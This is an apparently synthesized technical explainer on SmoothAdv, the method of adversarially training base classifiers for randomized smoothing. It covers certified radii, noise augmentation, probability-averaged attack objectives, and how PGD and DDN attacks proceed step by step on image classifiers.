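# Adversarial training for randomized smoothing: SmoothAdv, the choice between PGD and DDN attacks, and the number of attack steps

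## Background: smoothed classifiers, certificates and adversarial training

Randomized smoothing makes an image classifier's predictions provably stable. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs a neural network on each copy and returns the most common class. The size of the majority then gives a distance within which no change to the image can alter the answer. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) introduced SmoothAdv, which increases these distances by training the network on images that an attack has altered. Using SmoothAdv requires choosing between two attacks, PGD (projected gradient descent) and DDN (decoupled direction and norm), and deciding how many steps the attack may take on each image.

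### Surviving attacks and proving stability

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, and on purpose, so that a classifier gets it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change that would push an image into a different class, and for every network and every image they tried they found one that was barely visible. Chance does not easily produce such changes. On handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 brought accuracy down to 0%. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable and still left accuracy at 51%. Classifiers have not outgrown the weakness since, as Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) point out in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*

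Most early defences changed the network or its training until the attacks known at the time stopped working. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe how adversarial training weakened the first one-step attacks, so attackers began using several steps. Defensive distillation (retraining a network on its own softened outputs) countered those attacks, but newer ones defeated it. Part of the difficulty is that a defence that stops one attack may still fail against a better one that nobody has tried.

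A certified defence instead provides a certified radius for a given input, with a proof that no perturbation shorter than that radius can change the prediction, however the attacker finds it. Length here means the $\ell_2$ norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) calculate in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that a perturbation of length 1.0 could change one pixel by the full 255 brightness levels, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each.

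The two kinds of defence are measured differently. Certified accuracy at radius $r$ is the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least $r$. Empirical accuracy is the share it still gets right after a particular attack. Salman and colleagues describe certified accuracy as a lower bound on true robust accuracy and empirical accuracy as an upper bound. If a classifier has 40% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 and classifies 55% of images correctly under an attack of that size, its true robust accuracy at that radius is between 40% and 55%. A stronger attack or a tighter proof could narrow the gap.

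Certificates are sound but not complete, so an input without one may still be safe. A certificate also shows only that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. Cullen and colleagues give the example of a classifier that returns the same class with probability 0.75 on every input. Every input gets a certificate, but the classifier is useless. Certified accuracy exposes this problem on a test set because it counts only correct predictions, but a deployed system has no labels to check against.

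Other certification methods, some older than smoothing, analyze the network itself, either layer by layer or with exact solvers. In 2019 none of them worked on networks large enough for realistic photographs. That has since changed somewhat. In a comparison that Zargarbashi and colleagues published in November 2026, a 2023 verification method reaches 35.0% certified accuracy on ImageNet at the small radius of 0.14, with a single run of the network per image. Smoothing reaches 56.1% at that radius but needs 2,000 runs per image. The two figures come from different architectures, so the comparison is rough.

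### The smoothed classifier and its certificate

The construction starts from a base classifier $f$, which can be any function from images to classes and in practice is a neural network. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the class that $f$ returns most often under Gaussian noise:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_{c}\ \Pr\left[f(x+\eta) = c\right], \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Here $\eta$ is a noise vector with an independent entry for every pixel value, and the noise level $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of each entry. Write $p_A$ for the probability of the most likely class at $x$ and $p_B$ for the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues prove that $g$ returns the same class at every point closer to $x$ than

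$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

$\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. Its inverse, $\Phi^{-1}$, converts a probability to a number of standard deviations. For example, $\Phi^{-1}(0.5) = 0$, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9) \approx 1.28$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.1) \approx -1.28$.

Suppose $\sigma = 0.5$ and the base classifier predicts the top class on 90% of noisy copies. The runner-up can then have at most 10%, so the formula gives $R = 0.25 \times (1.28 + 1.28)$, or about 0.64. The calculation does not use the network's architecture, size or training method.

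A vote under noise limits what an attacker can do because the vote shares cannot change quickly as the image moves. Moving the image by $\delta$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by $\delta$, and if $\delta$ is short compared with $\sigma$, the new cloud overlaps heavily with the old one. Salman and colleagues make this exact in an appendix. Let $p_c(x)$ be the vote share of class $c$ at $x$. They show that $\Phi^{-1}(p_c(x))$ is Lipschitz with constant $1/\sigma$, so moving the input by a distance $d$ changes its value by at most $d/\sigma$.

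The proof bounds how steeply a vote share can change. Suppose first that $\sigma = 1$. The slope of $p_c$ in a unit direction $u$ is the expected value of $\eta \cdot u$, where noise draws count as zero unless $f$ returns $c$. Among all regions with total share $p$, the half-space of draws that lie furthest along $u$ gives the largest slope, $\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(p))$, where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. The slope of $\Phi^{-1}$ at $p$ is the reciprocal of this value, so by the chain rule the slope of $\Phi^{-1}(p_c)$ is at most 1. For a general noise level $\sigma$, it is at most $1/\sigma$.

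A perturbation of length $d$ can lower the top class's probability by at most $d/\sigma$ on the $\Phi^{-1}$ scale and raise the runner-up's by at most the same amount. The prediction can change only once the two meet, which requires $2d/\sigma \ge \Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)$. The smallest such $d$ is the certified radius $R$.

The extra step of applying $\Phi^{-1}$ is worthwhile. Salman and colleagues also prove a simpler bound on the slope of $p_c$ itself, but in the example above it certifies a radius of only 0.25. That bound can never certify more than about $0.63\sigma$, even when the vote is unanimous, whereas the radius from the $\Phi^{-1}$ version grows without limit as $p_A$ approaches 1.

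Cohen and colleagues had derived the same radius using the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistical hypothesis testing, where the worst case is also a half-space. Earlier guarantees were valid but gave smaller radii. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) traces them from a first version by Lecuyer and colleagues, based on differential privacy, to a tighter one by Li and colleagues that used Rényi divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. Cohen and colleagues' radius is the largest that can be certified from $p_A$ and $p_B$ alone, because for any perturbation longer than $R$, some base classifier with the same $p_A$ and $p_B$ has a smoothed prediction that changes. A given network may still be stable far beyond $R$. Cohen and colleagues construct a case where the smoothed prediction is the same everywhere, but the formula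 certifies a radius arbitrarily close to zero.

### Certification by sampling, and the ceiling it sets

For a deep network, $p_A$ cannot be computed exactly. Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling, and Salman and colleagues kept their procedure and settings. The procedure first guesses the top class from the base classifier's predictions on 100 noisy copies of the input. It then classifies 100,000 fresh copies and uses the count for the guessed class to compute a lower confidence bound $\underline{p_A}$, which exceeds $p_A$ with probability at most 0.001. It uses $1-\underline{p_A}$ for $p_B$, which simplifies the radius to $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p_A})$. If $\underline{p_A}$ is not above one half, the procedure abstains, returning neither a class nor a radius, and the input counts against certified accuracy.

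Sampling reduces the radius only slightly in the middle of the range. If 90,000 of the 100,000 copies agree, the bound is about 0.897 and the radius falls from 0.64 to 0.63. The reduction is much larger at the top of the range. Even if all $n$ copies agree, the true $p_A$ could still be slightly below 1, and the best available bound at failure rate $\alpha$ is $\alpha^{1/n}$. For $\alpha = 0.001$ and $n = 100{,}000$ this is 0.99993, and $\Phi^{-1}(0.99993)$ is about 3.8. No input can therefore receive a radius above roughly $3.8\sigma$, however stable the classifier is. More sampling raises this limit slowly, from $3.2\sigma$ with 10,000 copies to about $4.35\sigma$ with a million.

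The ceiling is visible in published results, nearly all of which come from two image collections. CIFAR-10 contains colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, and researchers often certify its whole test set of 10,000. ImageNet contains photographs in 1,000 classes, and network inputs are usually 224 by 224 pixels. Cohen and colleagues and Salman and colleagues each certified 500 ImageNet images. With so few images, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so a difference of one or two points between ImageNet entries may be due to chance.

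The following table gives Cohen and colleagues' certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 from 2019, in percent, with the ceiling for each noise level added.

| | σ = 0.12 | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.50 | σ = 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on radius | 0.46 | 0.95 | 1.91 | 3.81 |
| Accuracy at radius 0 | 83 | 77 | 66 | 47 |
| Accuracy at radius 0.25 | 60 | 61 | 55 | 41 |
| Accuracy at radius 0.5 | 0 | 42 | 43 | 34 |
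| Accuracy at radius 0.75 | 0 | 25 | 32 | 28 |
| Accuracy at radius 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 22 | 22 |
| Accuracy at radius 1.25 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 17 |
| Accuracy at radius 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 14 |

With $\sigma = 0.25$, the classifier certifies a quarter of the test set at radius 0.75 and nothing at 1.0. The drop is due to the sample size and is not evidence that the classifier suddenly weakens at that distance. The same arithmetic resolves a small inconsistency in the 2019 paper. Its summary table for ImageNet lists the 19% accuracy at radius 2.0 under $\sigma = 0.50$, which cannot certify anything beyond 1.91. The fuller table in the appendix lists the 19% under $\sigma = 1.00$ and zero under $\sigma = 0.50$.

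Sampling also takes up most of the method's computing time after training. In 2019, certifying an image on one graphics card took 15 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds for ImageNet, while predicting an ImageNet image's class from 100 noisy copies, without a certificate, took 0.15 seconds. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, still describe tens of thousands of network runs per certified input as typical, and propose replacing most of them with an analytic calculation. Zargarbashi and colleagues reduce the certification step to a single run, but their guarantee holds on average over inputs rather than for each one.

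### Training the base classifier on noise

The certificate holds for any base classifier, but it is useless for most of them. Certifying radius $r$ requires the base classifier to return the right class on more than a fraction $\Phi(r/\sigma)$ of noisy copies. For $r = 0.5$ and $\sigma = 0.25$, that fraction is 97.7%. Raising the noise level $\sigma$ to 0.5 lowers the requirement to 84% but makes the copies harder to classify. In the table above, higher noise levels allow larger radii to be certified, but accuracy at radius 0 falls from 83% to 47%.

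A network trained only on clean images does badly at this task. In high dimensions, almost none of a Gaussian's mass lies near its centre. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so at $\sigma = 0.5$ its noise vector typically has a length of about 28, more than forty times the radius of 0.64 in the worked example. The distributions of noisy and clean images hardly overlap, and ordinary training does not prepare a network for the noisy ones. In *Denoised Smoothing*, Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) reported that an ordinary ImageNet network had 4% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, compared with 52% for one trained with noise. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.25, the figures were 7% and 59%.

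Cohen and colleagues' remedy, which they took over from Lecuyer and colleagues, is Gaussian noise augmentation: add fresh noise to each training image and otherwise train as usual. They also give a reason why this should work. For an image $x$ with label $y$, one would like to maximise the logarithm of the probability that $f$ returns $y$ under noise. That quantity has no useful gradient, because $f$ jumps from one class to another, so replace the jump with the network's own smooth probability $F_y$ for the class $y$. Then

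$$\log \Pr\left[f(x+\eta) = y\right] \;\approx\; \log \mathbb{E}\left[F_y(x+\eta)\right] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\left[\log F_y(x+\eta)\right],$$

where the inequality is Jensen's. The right-hand side is the negative of the ordinary cross-entropy loss on noisy copies. Noise augmentation thus raises a lower bound on an approximation to the desired quantity, which is a reasonable justification but a loose one.

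Cohen and colleagues varied the noise level in training while keeping it fixed at 0.50 for certification, and found that certified accuracy was best when the two levels matched. Too little training noise seemed to do more harm than too much. They suspected that a better training scheme existed, perhaps one that aimed directly at certified accuracy for a chosen radius.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

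Noise augmentation exposes the network to random changes around each training image. Adversarial training exposes it to the worst change that an attack can find. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the idea its standard form:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\ \max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right].$$

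Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $L$ for its loss on an image with label $y$, and $\epsilon$ for the attack budget, the largest perturbation allowed. The formula uses an $\ell_2$ limit, which matches Gaussian smoothing, whereas their own experiments limited the largest change to any single pixel. The inner maximisation is an attack that searches for the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the perturbed image instead of the original. In practice the two alternate, with one attack and then one weight update for each batch of images.

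The inner problem has no exact solution for neural networks, so an attack follows the gradient for some number of steps and returns the best perturbation it has found. A low value of the whole expression would guarantee robustness on the training images if this perturbation were always the strongest, but a stronger one may lie nearby. Adversarial training by itself is therefore an empirical defence. It also takes a lot of computation, since every image needs its own search at every pass through the data. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) says that early attempts at such training were impractical because this inner loop took too much computation.

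Adversarial training can train the base classifier on harder examples than random noise alone provides, but it lacks the provable guarantee that smoothing gives. SmoothAdv combines the two by training the base classifier on adversarial examples found by attacking the smoothed classifier. In the SmoothAdv paper, Salman and colleagues state that they did not change the certification method, so any gain in certified accuracy has to come from a base classifier that classifies more of the noisy copies correctly.

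## The SmoothAdv objective and training procedure

To defeat a smoothed classifier, an attacker has to move the image to a point where the correct class loses the vote. For an image $x$ with label $y$, the attacker therefore looks for a nearby point $x'$ at which as few noisy copies as possible still get the label $y$:

$$\min_{\|x'-x\|_2 \le \epsilon}\ \Pr\left[f(x'+\eta) = y\right].$$

As with noise augmentation, the vote has no useful gradient, so Salman and colleagues replace it with the network's own probability for the correct class, $F_y$, which the softmax function computes from the network's class scores. SmoothAdv maximises the cross-entropy loss of the average of $F_y$ over the noise:

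$$\hat{x} = \arg\max_{\|x'-x\|_2 \le \epsilon}\ \left(-\log \mathbb{E}\left[F_y(x'+\eta)\right]\right).$$

The logarithm has no effect on which point is best, since any $x'$ that minimises the average probability also maximises this loss.

In an appendix, Salman and colleagues derive the same formula by starting from the vote. Softmax has a sharpness parameter $\beta$ that multiplies the scores. As $\beta$ grows, the highest-scoring class takes nearly all the probability, and the average probability approaches the vote share. An ordinary network has $\beta = 1$. A larger value would approximate the vote more closely but bring back the jumps that make the vote hard to optimise. They leave open whether some value above 1 would improve the attack or the training.

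The average probability and the majority vote can favor different classes. Suppose there are two classes, and the base classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.55 on three of five noisy copies and 0.05 on the other two. The correct class wins the vote by three to two, although its average probability is only 0.35. An attack that stopped there would have pushed the average toward the wrong class without changing the smoothed classifier's prediction. Salman and colleagues report that, in practice, the examples they find by attacking the average probabilities also work well against the vote.

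### Averaging probabilities or averaging losses

Cohen and colleagues had already attacked a smoothed classifier with a very similar formula, in which the logarithm and the expectation change places:

$$\arg\max_{\|x'-x\|_2 \le \epsilon}\ \mathbb{E}\left[-\log F_y(x'+\eta)\right].$$

This version computes a loss for each noisy copy and averages the losses, whereas SmoothAdv averages the probabilities and computes one loss. If the probabilities of the correct class for two copies are 0.9 and 0.1, their average is 0.5, so the SmoothAdv loss is 0.69. The separate losses are 0.11 and 2.30, and their average is 1.20.

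By Jensen's inequality, the averaged loss is always at least as large as the SmoothAdv loss. The same inequality justified noise augmentation, where training lowers the averaged loss and therefore lowers an upper bound on the SmoothAdv loss. An attack tries to raise the loss instead, and raising the upper bound need not raise the SmoothAdv loss. The following table shows an example, again with two classes, so a copy votes correctly when its probability for the correct class is above 0.5.

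| | Probabilities of the correct class | SmoothAdv loss | Averaged loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.69 | 1.20 |
| Flip the first copy's vote | 0.4 and 0.1 | 1.39 | 1.61 |
| Push the second copy further | 0.9 and 0.001 | 0.80 | 3.51 |

The second copy is already misclassified at the start, so pushing it further changes no votes, but it raises the averaged loss far more than flipping the first copy does. Pushing the second copy further barely raises the SmoothAdv loss, because lowering a probability from 0.1 to zero hardly changes the average probability.

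The gradients show the same preference. Write $F_i$ for the probability of the correct class on the $i$-th of $m$ noisy copies. Then

$$\nabla\left(-\log \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i} F_i\right) = -\frac{\sum_i \nabla F_i}{\sum_i F_i}, \qquad \nabla\left(-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i}\log F_i\right) = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i}\frac{\nabla F_i}{F_i}.$$

SmoothAdv, on the left, gives every $\nabla F_i$ the same weight, while the averaged loss, on the right, weights each in proportion to $1/F_i$. For probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the SmoothAdv weights are 1 and 1, and the averaged-loss weights are 0.56 and 5, so the averaged loss gives nine times as much weight to the copy that the attack has already fooled as to the one it still needs to fool.

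The size of $\nabla F_i$ matters too, because softmax probabilities flatten out near 0 and 1. This effect can be seen by measuring a copy's position by its log-odds, $\log(F_i/(1-F_i))$. A small change in the log-odds changes $F_i$ by $F_i(1-F_i)$ times as much. A copy's contribution to the SmoothAdv gradient is therefore proportional to $F_i(1-F_i)$, which is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5, 0.09 at 0.9 or 0.1, and about 0.01 at 0.99 or 0.01. Its contribution to the averaged-loss gradient is proportional to $1-F_i$, which keeps rising as the copy becomes more badly misclassified. SmoothAdv therefore concentrates on copies with probabilities near 0.5, whose votes a small move is most likely to change.

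The experimental evidence against the averaged loss is weaker than this argument. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues used this loss to attack an ImageNet classifier with $\sigma = 0.25$, taking 20 steps of length 0.1 and estimating each gradient from 1,000 noise samples. For images that the classifier got right and certified at radius $R$, they found an adversarial example within $1.5R$ in 17% of cases and within $2R$ in 53%. They also remarked that their formula was not the one an attacker really cares about, and that effective attacks on smoothing were outside their paper's scope.

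Salman and colleagues cite this as a finding that such attacks are not effective, and call the choice of objective crucial in practice. That reading of the numbers seems a little strong to me, since an attack that succeeds half the time at $2R$ is at least partly effective.

The failures are also hard to interpret, because the classifier may have had no adversarial example within that distance. The main support for the SmoothAdv objective is the gradient argument.

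### Estimating the gradient

Neither expectation has a closed form for a deep network, so the attack has to estimate its gradient from samples. Salman and colleagues draw $m$ noise vectors $\eta_1, \dots, \eta_m$ and put the sample average in place of the expectation:

$$\nabla_{x'}\left(-\log\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}F_y(x'+\eta_i)\right)\right).$$

Statisticians call this a plug-in estimator. Each evaluation runs the network on $m$ noisy copies of the input and backpropagates through all of them, so Salman and colleagues trained only with $m$ = 1, 2, 4 or 8.

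If $F$ is smooth, the estimate converges to the true gradient as $m$ grows. For any fixed $m$ it is biased, because the expected logarithm of a sample average differs from the logarithm of the true mean. Suppose half the noisy copies give the correct class a probability of 0.9 and the other half give it 0.1. The true SmoothAdv loss is then 0.69, but the plug-in loss averages 1.20 with one noise sample, 0.95 with two, 0.80 with four and 0.74 with eight.

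The value for one sample equals the averaged loss from the previous example because, with $m = 1$, there is nothing to average before taking the logarithm. The expected plug-in loss is then exactly the formula that Salman and colleagues reject. Larger values of $m$ move it towards the SmoothAdv objective. Salman and colleagues report that, despite its bias, this estimator gave both their strongest attacks and their best certified classifiers.

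They also tried an unbiased alternative. Since the logarithm does not affect which point is best, an attack can simply lower the average probability, and Stein's lemma gives the gradient of that average without differentiating the network:

$$\nabla_{x'}\,\mathbb{E}\left[F_y(x'+\eta)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\eta}{\sigma^2}\,F_y(x'+\eta)\right].$$

The right-hand side weights each noise vector by the probability of the correct class after adding it. Vectors that give higher probabilities get more weight, so the weighted average points towards higher probability, and the attack moves the opposite way. Computing this average takes less time and memory than backpropagation. The method also works directly on votes, without softmax, because the formula holds even when $F_y$ jumps between 0 and 1.

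In practice the attack was weak. Salman and colleagues tried it with up to 512 noise samples and compared it with the plug-in estimator at 128. They guessed that the estimate varied too much from one set of samples to the next.

A rough calculation supports the guess. Suppose a flat decision boundary passes through the image, so that half the noisy copies fall on each side. Let $d$ be the number of pixel values. The true gradient of the vote share has length $1/(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})$, while the random error in an estimate from $m$ samples has a typical length of about $\sqrt{d/(2m)}/\sigma$. These lengths are equal when $m = \pi d$, which is about 9,650 samples for a CIFAR-10 image and over 470,000 for an ImageNet image. With 512 samples on CIFAR-10, the error is still more than four times as long as the gradient.

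### The training loop

SmoothAdv training repeats the following procedure for each mini-batch, which contained 256 images on CIFAR-10 and 400 on ImageNet.

1. Draw $m$ noise vectors for each image.
2. Set the adversarial example $\hat{x}$ equal to the original image.
3. Add the $m$ noise vectors to $\hat{x}$, compute the plug-in gradient and move $\hat{x}$ by one step of PGD or DDN. Do this $T$ times with the same noise vectors.
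4. Add those noise vectors to the final $\hat{x}$ and give all $m$ noisy copies the original label $y$.
5. Update the network's weights once, using the noisy copies from the whole batch.

The weight update minimises the ordinary cross-entropy averaged over the noisy copies, not the SmoothAdv loss, as *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) explains. This averaged loss is a poor target for an attack but a sensible one for training, because it gives the most weight to misclassified copies, which are the ones the network needs to learn. It is also an upper bound on the SmoothAdv loss, so minimising it lowers that bound.

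Reusing the noise gives the attack the same objective at every step. At $\sigma = 0.5$, two independent noise vectors for a CIFAR-10 image typically lie about 39 apart, while the largest attack budget in the CIFAR-10 experiments was 2. With fresh noise at every step and a small $m$, successive gradients would come from distant parts of the input space and might largely cancel. Salman and colleagues say that reuse helps stabilise the attack, but they offer this as an intuition, not a measured result.

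The perturbation may work better against the noise vectors used in the attack than against noise in general. This matters less in training than in evaluation, because the weight update uses the same noisy copies as the attack, and the next pass through the data draws new noise. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (2022) describes a related attack on another kind of smoothed model, with eight noise samples held fixed for 20 inner steps. That attack became much less effective at high noise levels.

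The attack budget is zero in the first epoch (one pass through the training data), rises linearly over the first ten epochs, and then stays constant. Training therefore begins as plain noise augmentation. Training lasted 150 epochs in total on CIFAR-10 and 90 on ImageNet.

SmoothAdv adds noise and perturbations to the original pixel values, and the network's first layer then standardises the colours. This keeps $\sigma$, $\epsilon$ and the certified radius in the same units. Salman and colleagues kept the network architectures, batch sizes and learning-rate schedule of Cohen and colleagues, so that the attack would be the main difference between the two sets of experiments. On CIFAR-10 they also changed the number of epochs, which slightly confounds that comparison.

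### One noise sample and ordinary adversarial training

With $m = 1$, the SmoothAdv loss and the averaged loss are both $-\log F_y(x'+\eta)$. Because the noise vector stays fixed during the attack, moving $x'$ within $\epsilon$ of $x$ is the same as moving $x'+\eta$ within $\epsilon$ of the noisy image $x+\eta$. SmoothAdv with PGD and one noise sample is therefore ordinary adversarial training of the base classifier on noisy images.

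Unlike the usual procedure, SmoothAdv runs the attack with the noise already added to the image. Attacking the clean image and then adding noise would also produce a perturbed, noisy image, but the perturbation would be computed at the clean image. At $\sigma = 0.5$, a noisy CIFAR-10 image lies at an $\ell_2$ distance of about 28 from the clean one, and a perturbation that raises the loss at the clean image may not raise it at the noisy one.

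In 2019 Salman and colleagues compared SmoothAdv with two versions of adversarial training on the base classifier. One trained on adversarial examples of clean images, without noise. The other found adversarial examples the same way, then added Gaussian noise to them before the weight update. All three methods used two PGD steps, and SmoothAdv used one noise sample. The experiment covered attack budgets of 0.25, 0.5, 1.0 and 2.0 and noise levels of 0.12, 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. For each radius, they plotted each method's best certified accuracy across all these settings.

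SmoothAdv performed best overall, and Salman and colleagues describe its advantage as noticeable at all radii. The version without noise is at a disadvantage because its base classifier never trains on the noisy images it must classify during certification. The version with noise added afterwards is a more informative comparison because it also trains on noisy adversarial examples. Its lower accuracy therefore suggests that the difference comes from where the attack computes the perturbation. The paper reports the results only as curves of the best accuracies, so the size of the gap at any one setting is unclear.

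Salman and colleagues attribute the result to a match between SmoothAdv's training objective and what certification measures. With one noise sample, the order of the logarithm and the expectation makes no difference, so it cannot be part of that explanation. The experiment supports attacking noisy images, but it does not test whether averaging probabilities works better than averaging losses.

The same holds for all of their ImageNet classifiers, which used one noise sample. In 2019, adversarial training on noisy images was enough to bring the best of these classifiers to 56% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, compared with 49% for noise augmentation.

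On CIFAR-10, classifiers trained with more noise samples tended to have higher certified accuracy, which could mean that the objective matters. But extra samples also make each gradient less variable and supply more noisy copies for the weight update. Separating these effects would require a run with, say, eight noise samples and the averaged loss in the attack, which Salman and colleagues do not report.

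### Why the certificate remains valid

SmoothAdv training replaces votes with probabilities, uses biased gradient estimates and stops the attack after a few steps, when it may not have found the worst perturbation. In an empirical defence, these approximations could leave weaknesses that testing with the same attack would also miss.

Certification does not have this problem, because it does not use the training loss or the adversarial examples, and the guarantee that Cohen and colleagues proved holds for any base classifier. If the training attack was too weak to be useful, the base classifier will classify fewer noisy copies correctly, and the procedure will return a smaller radius or abstain, but the risk of a false certificate stays the same.

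Abstention rates give some evidence that SmoothAdv training produces clearer majorities. At radius 2.0 on CIFAR-10, only classifiers with $\sigma = 1.00$ can certify any images, so the best classifiers from both 2019 papers used the same noise level. The certification procedure abstained on 29.5% of images for the classifier trained with noise alone and on 13.2% for the one trained with SmoothAdv.

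## How PGD and DDN search, and what a few steps allow

PGD and DDN both move an image $T$ steps along the same estimated gradient. PGD searches for the point with the highest loss within a fixed distance of the image, while DDN searches for the closest point that the classifier gets wrong. The original DDN experiments used 100 steps or more. SmoothAdv uses only two to ten, which limits DDN much more than it limits PGD.

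### The worst point and the nearest point

Write $\delta$ for the perturbation. PGD works directly on the SmoothAdv objective, with the constraint $\|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon$. DDN instead tries to solve

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad x+\delta \ \text{being misclassified}.$$

*Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) introduced DDN and explained why its problem is harder than PGD's. PGD constrains only the length of $\delta$, so an attack that exceeds the limit can shorten the perturbation and continue. DDN's constraint is that the network must misclassify the perturbed input, and there is no simple formula for finding the nearest misclassified point from an arbitrary starting point.

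Unlike DDN, the best earlier attack on the nearest-point problem, by Carlini and Wagner, needed a weight $C$. It minimised a length term plus $C$ times a misclassification term. The result is still correctly classified if $C$ is too small, and the perturbation is longer than necessary if $C$ is too large. On handwritten digits the best $C$ ranged from $2^{-11}$ to $2^5$ across images, so the attack also had to search for $C$. On CIFAR-10 it used about 36,000 gradient computations.

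Salman and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that DDN does not solve the problem SmoothAdv poses, but there is still a case for training on the nearest adversarial examples. In *MMA Training*, Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) show that lowering the loss at the shortest successful perturbation enlarges a network's margin, the distance from an input to the decision boundary. A fixed budget does this less precisely, because the training example lies well inside the correct region if the budget is much shorter than the image's margin, and far beyond the boundary if it is much longer. Their method therefore lets the budget vary from image to image. The argument depends on the attack finding the shortest successful perturbation, or something close to it.

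### PGD step by step

PGD starts from the unperturbed image, with $\delta_0 = 0$, and repeats three operations for $k = 1, \dots, T$.

1. Compute the gradient $g$ of the loss at $x + \delta_{k-1}$.
2. Take a step of fixed length $\alpha$ in that direction: $\delta' = \delta_{k-1} + \alpha\, g/\|g\|_2$.
3. If $\delta'$ is longer than $\epsilon$, shorten it to length $\epsilon$. The result is $\delta_k$.

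The attack returns $x + \delta_T$, whether or not the classifier gets it wrong. Dividing by $\|g\|_2$ keeps the gradient's size from affecting the step length. Rony and colleagues, who also normalize the gradient in DDN, point out that a network often gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, so the loss starts tiny and can grow by several orders of magnitude during an attack. Steps proportional to the raw gradient would be far too short at the start or far too long later.

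Salman and colleagues set $\alpha = 2\epsilon/T$, so the steps have a total length of $2\epsilon$, twice the distance from the image to the edge of the ball. An attack that keeps moving in one direction reaches the edge after half its steps and can use the rest to move along it. The default settings for $\ell_2$ PGD in Torchattacks, a library of attacks for PyTorch, follow the same rule, with $\epsilon = 1.0$, $T = 10$ and $\alpha = 0.2$.

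With $T = 2$, each step has length $\epsilon$, so the first reaches the edge of the ball for any $\epsilon$. If the angle between the first and second gradients is $\theta$, adding the second step gives a perturbation halfway between the two directions, with length $2\epsilon\cos(\theta/2)$. When $\theta$ is less than 120 degrees, this is longer than $\epsilon$, and PGD shortens it back to $\epsilon$. If the gradients are perpendicular, the final perturbation has length $\epsilon$ and lies at 45 degrees to both. Two-step PGD therefore reaches its full budget in the first step and uses the second gradient to correct its direction.

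On ImageNet, Salman and colleagues used PGD with a single step. The attack takes a step of length $2\epsilon$ and then shortens it to $\epsilon$, which makes it the one-step gradient attack that researchers had used since 2014. Training on such attacks had a poor reputation. Rony and colleagues cite Tramèr and colleagues' finding that a network can learn gradients that lead one-step attacks to easy examples, without becoming robust. *Efficient Robust Training via Backward Smoothing* (2022) describes how opinion changed after Wong, Rice and Kolter trained a reasonably robust model in 2020 by starting each one-step attack from a random point. SmoothAdv starts from the image itself, but its noise may have the same effect as a random start. Salman and colleagues did not test this.

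Torchattacks' adaptation of SmoothAdv's attack code starts from zero perturbation and averages the probabilities over noisy copies, as the original does. But it makes two changes that matter here. It limits how much each pixel can change, instead of the perturbation's $\ell_2$ length, and it draws fresh noise at every step.

### DDN step by step

DDN keeps track of a perturbation and, separately, its target length $\rho$, which is distinct from the budget $\epsilon$. The attack starts from the unperturbed image $x_0$ with $\rho_0 = 1$. For $k = 1, \dots, T$, it does the following:

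1. Compute the gradient $g$ at the current point $x_{k-1}$.
2. Take a step of length $\alpha_k$ along the gradient: $\delta' = \delta_{k-1} + \alpha_k\, g/\|g\|_2$.
3. Check the prediction at $x_{k-1}$. If it is wrong, set $\rho_k = (1-\gamma)\rho_{k-1}$. If it is right, set $\rho_k = (1+\gamma)\rho_{k-1}$.
4. Rescale the perturbation to the new length, $\delta_k = \rho_k\, \delta'/\|\delta'\|_2$, and set $x_k = x + \delta_k$, clipping any pixel value that has left the valid range.

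At the end, DDN returns the misclassified point with the shortest perturbation among those it visited. The gradient determines only the direction of the perturbation, because step 4 overwrites the length from step 2. The length depends only on whether the prediction was right. The attack is called Decoupled Direction and Norm because it sets the two separately.

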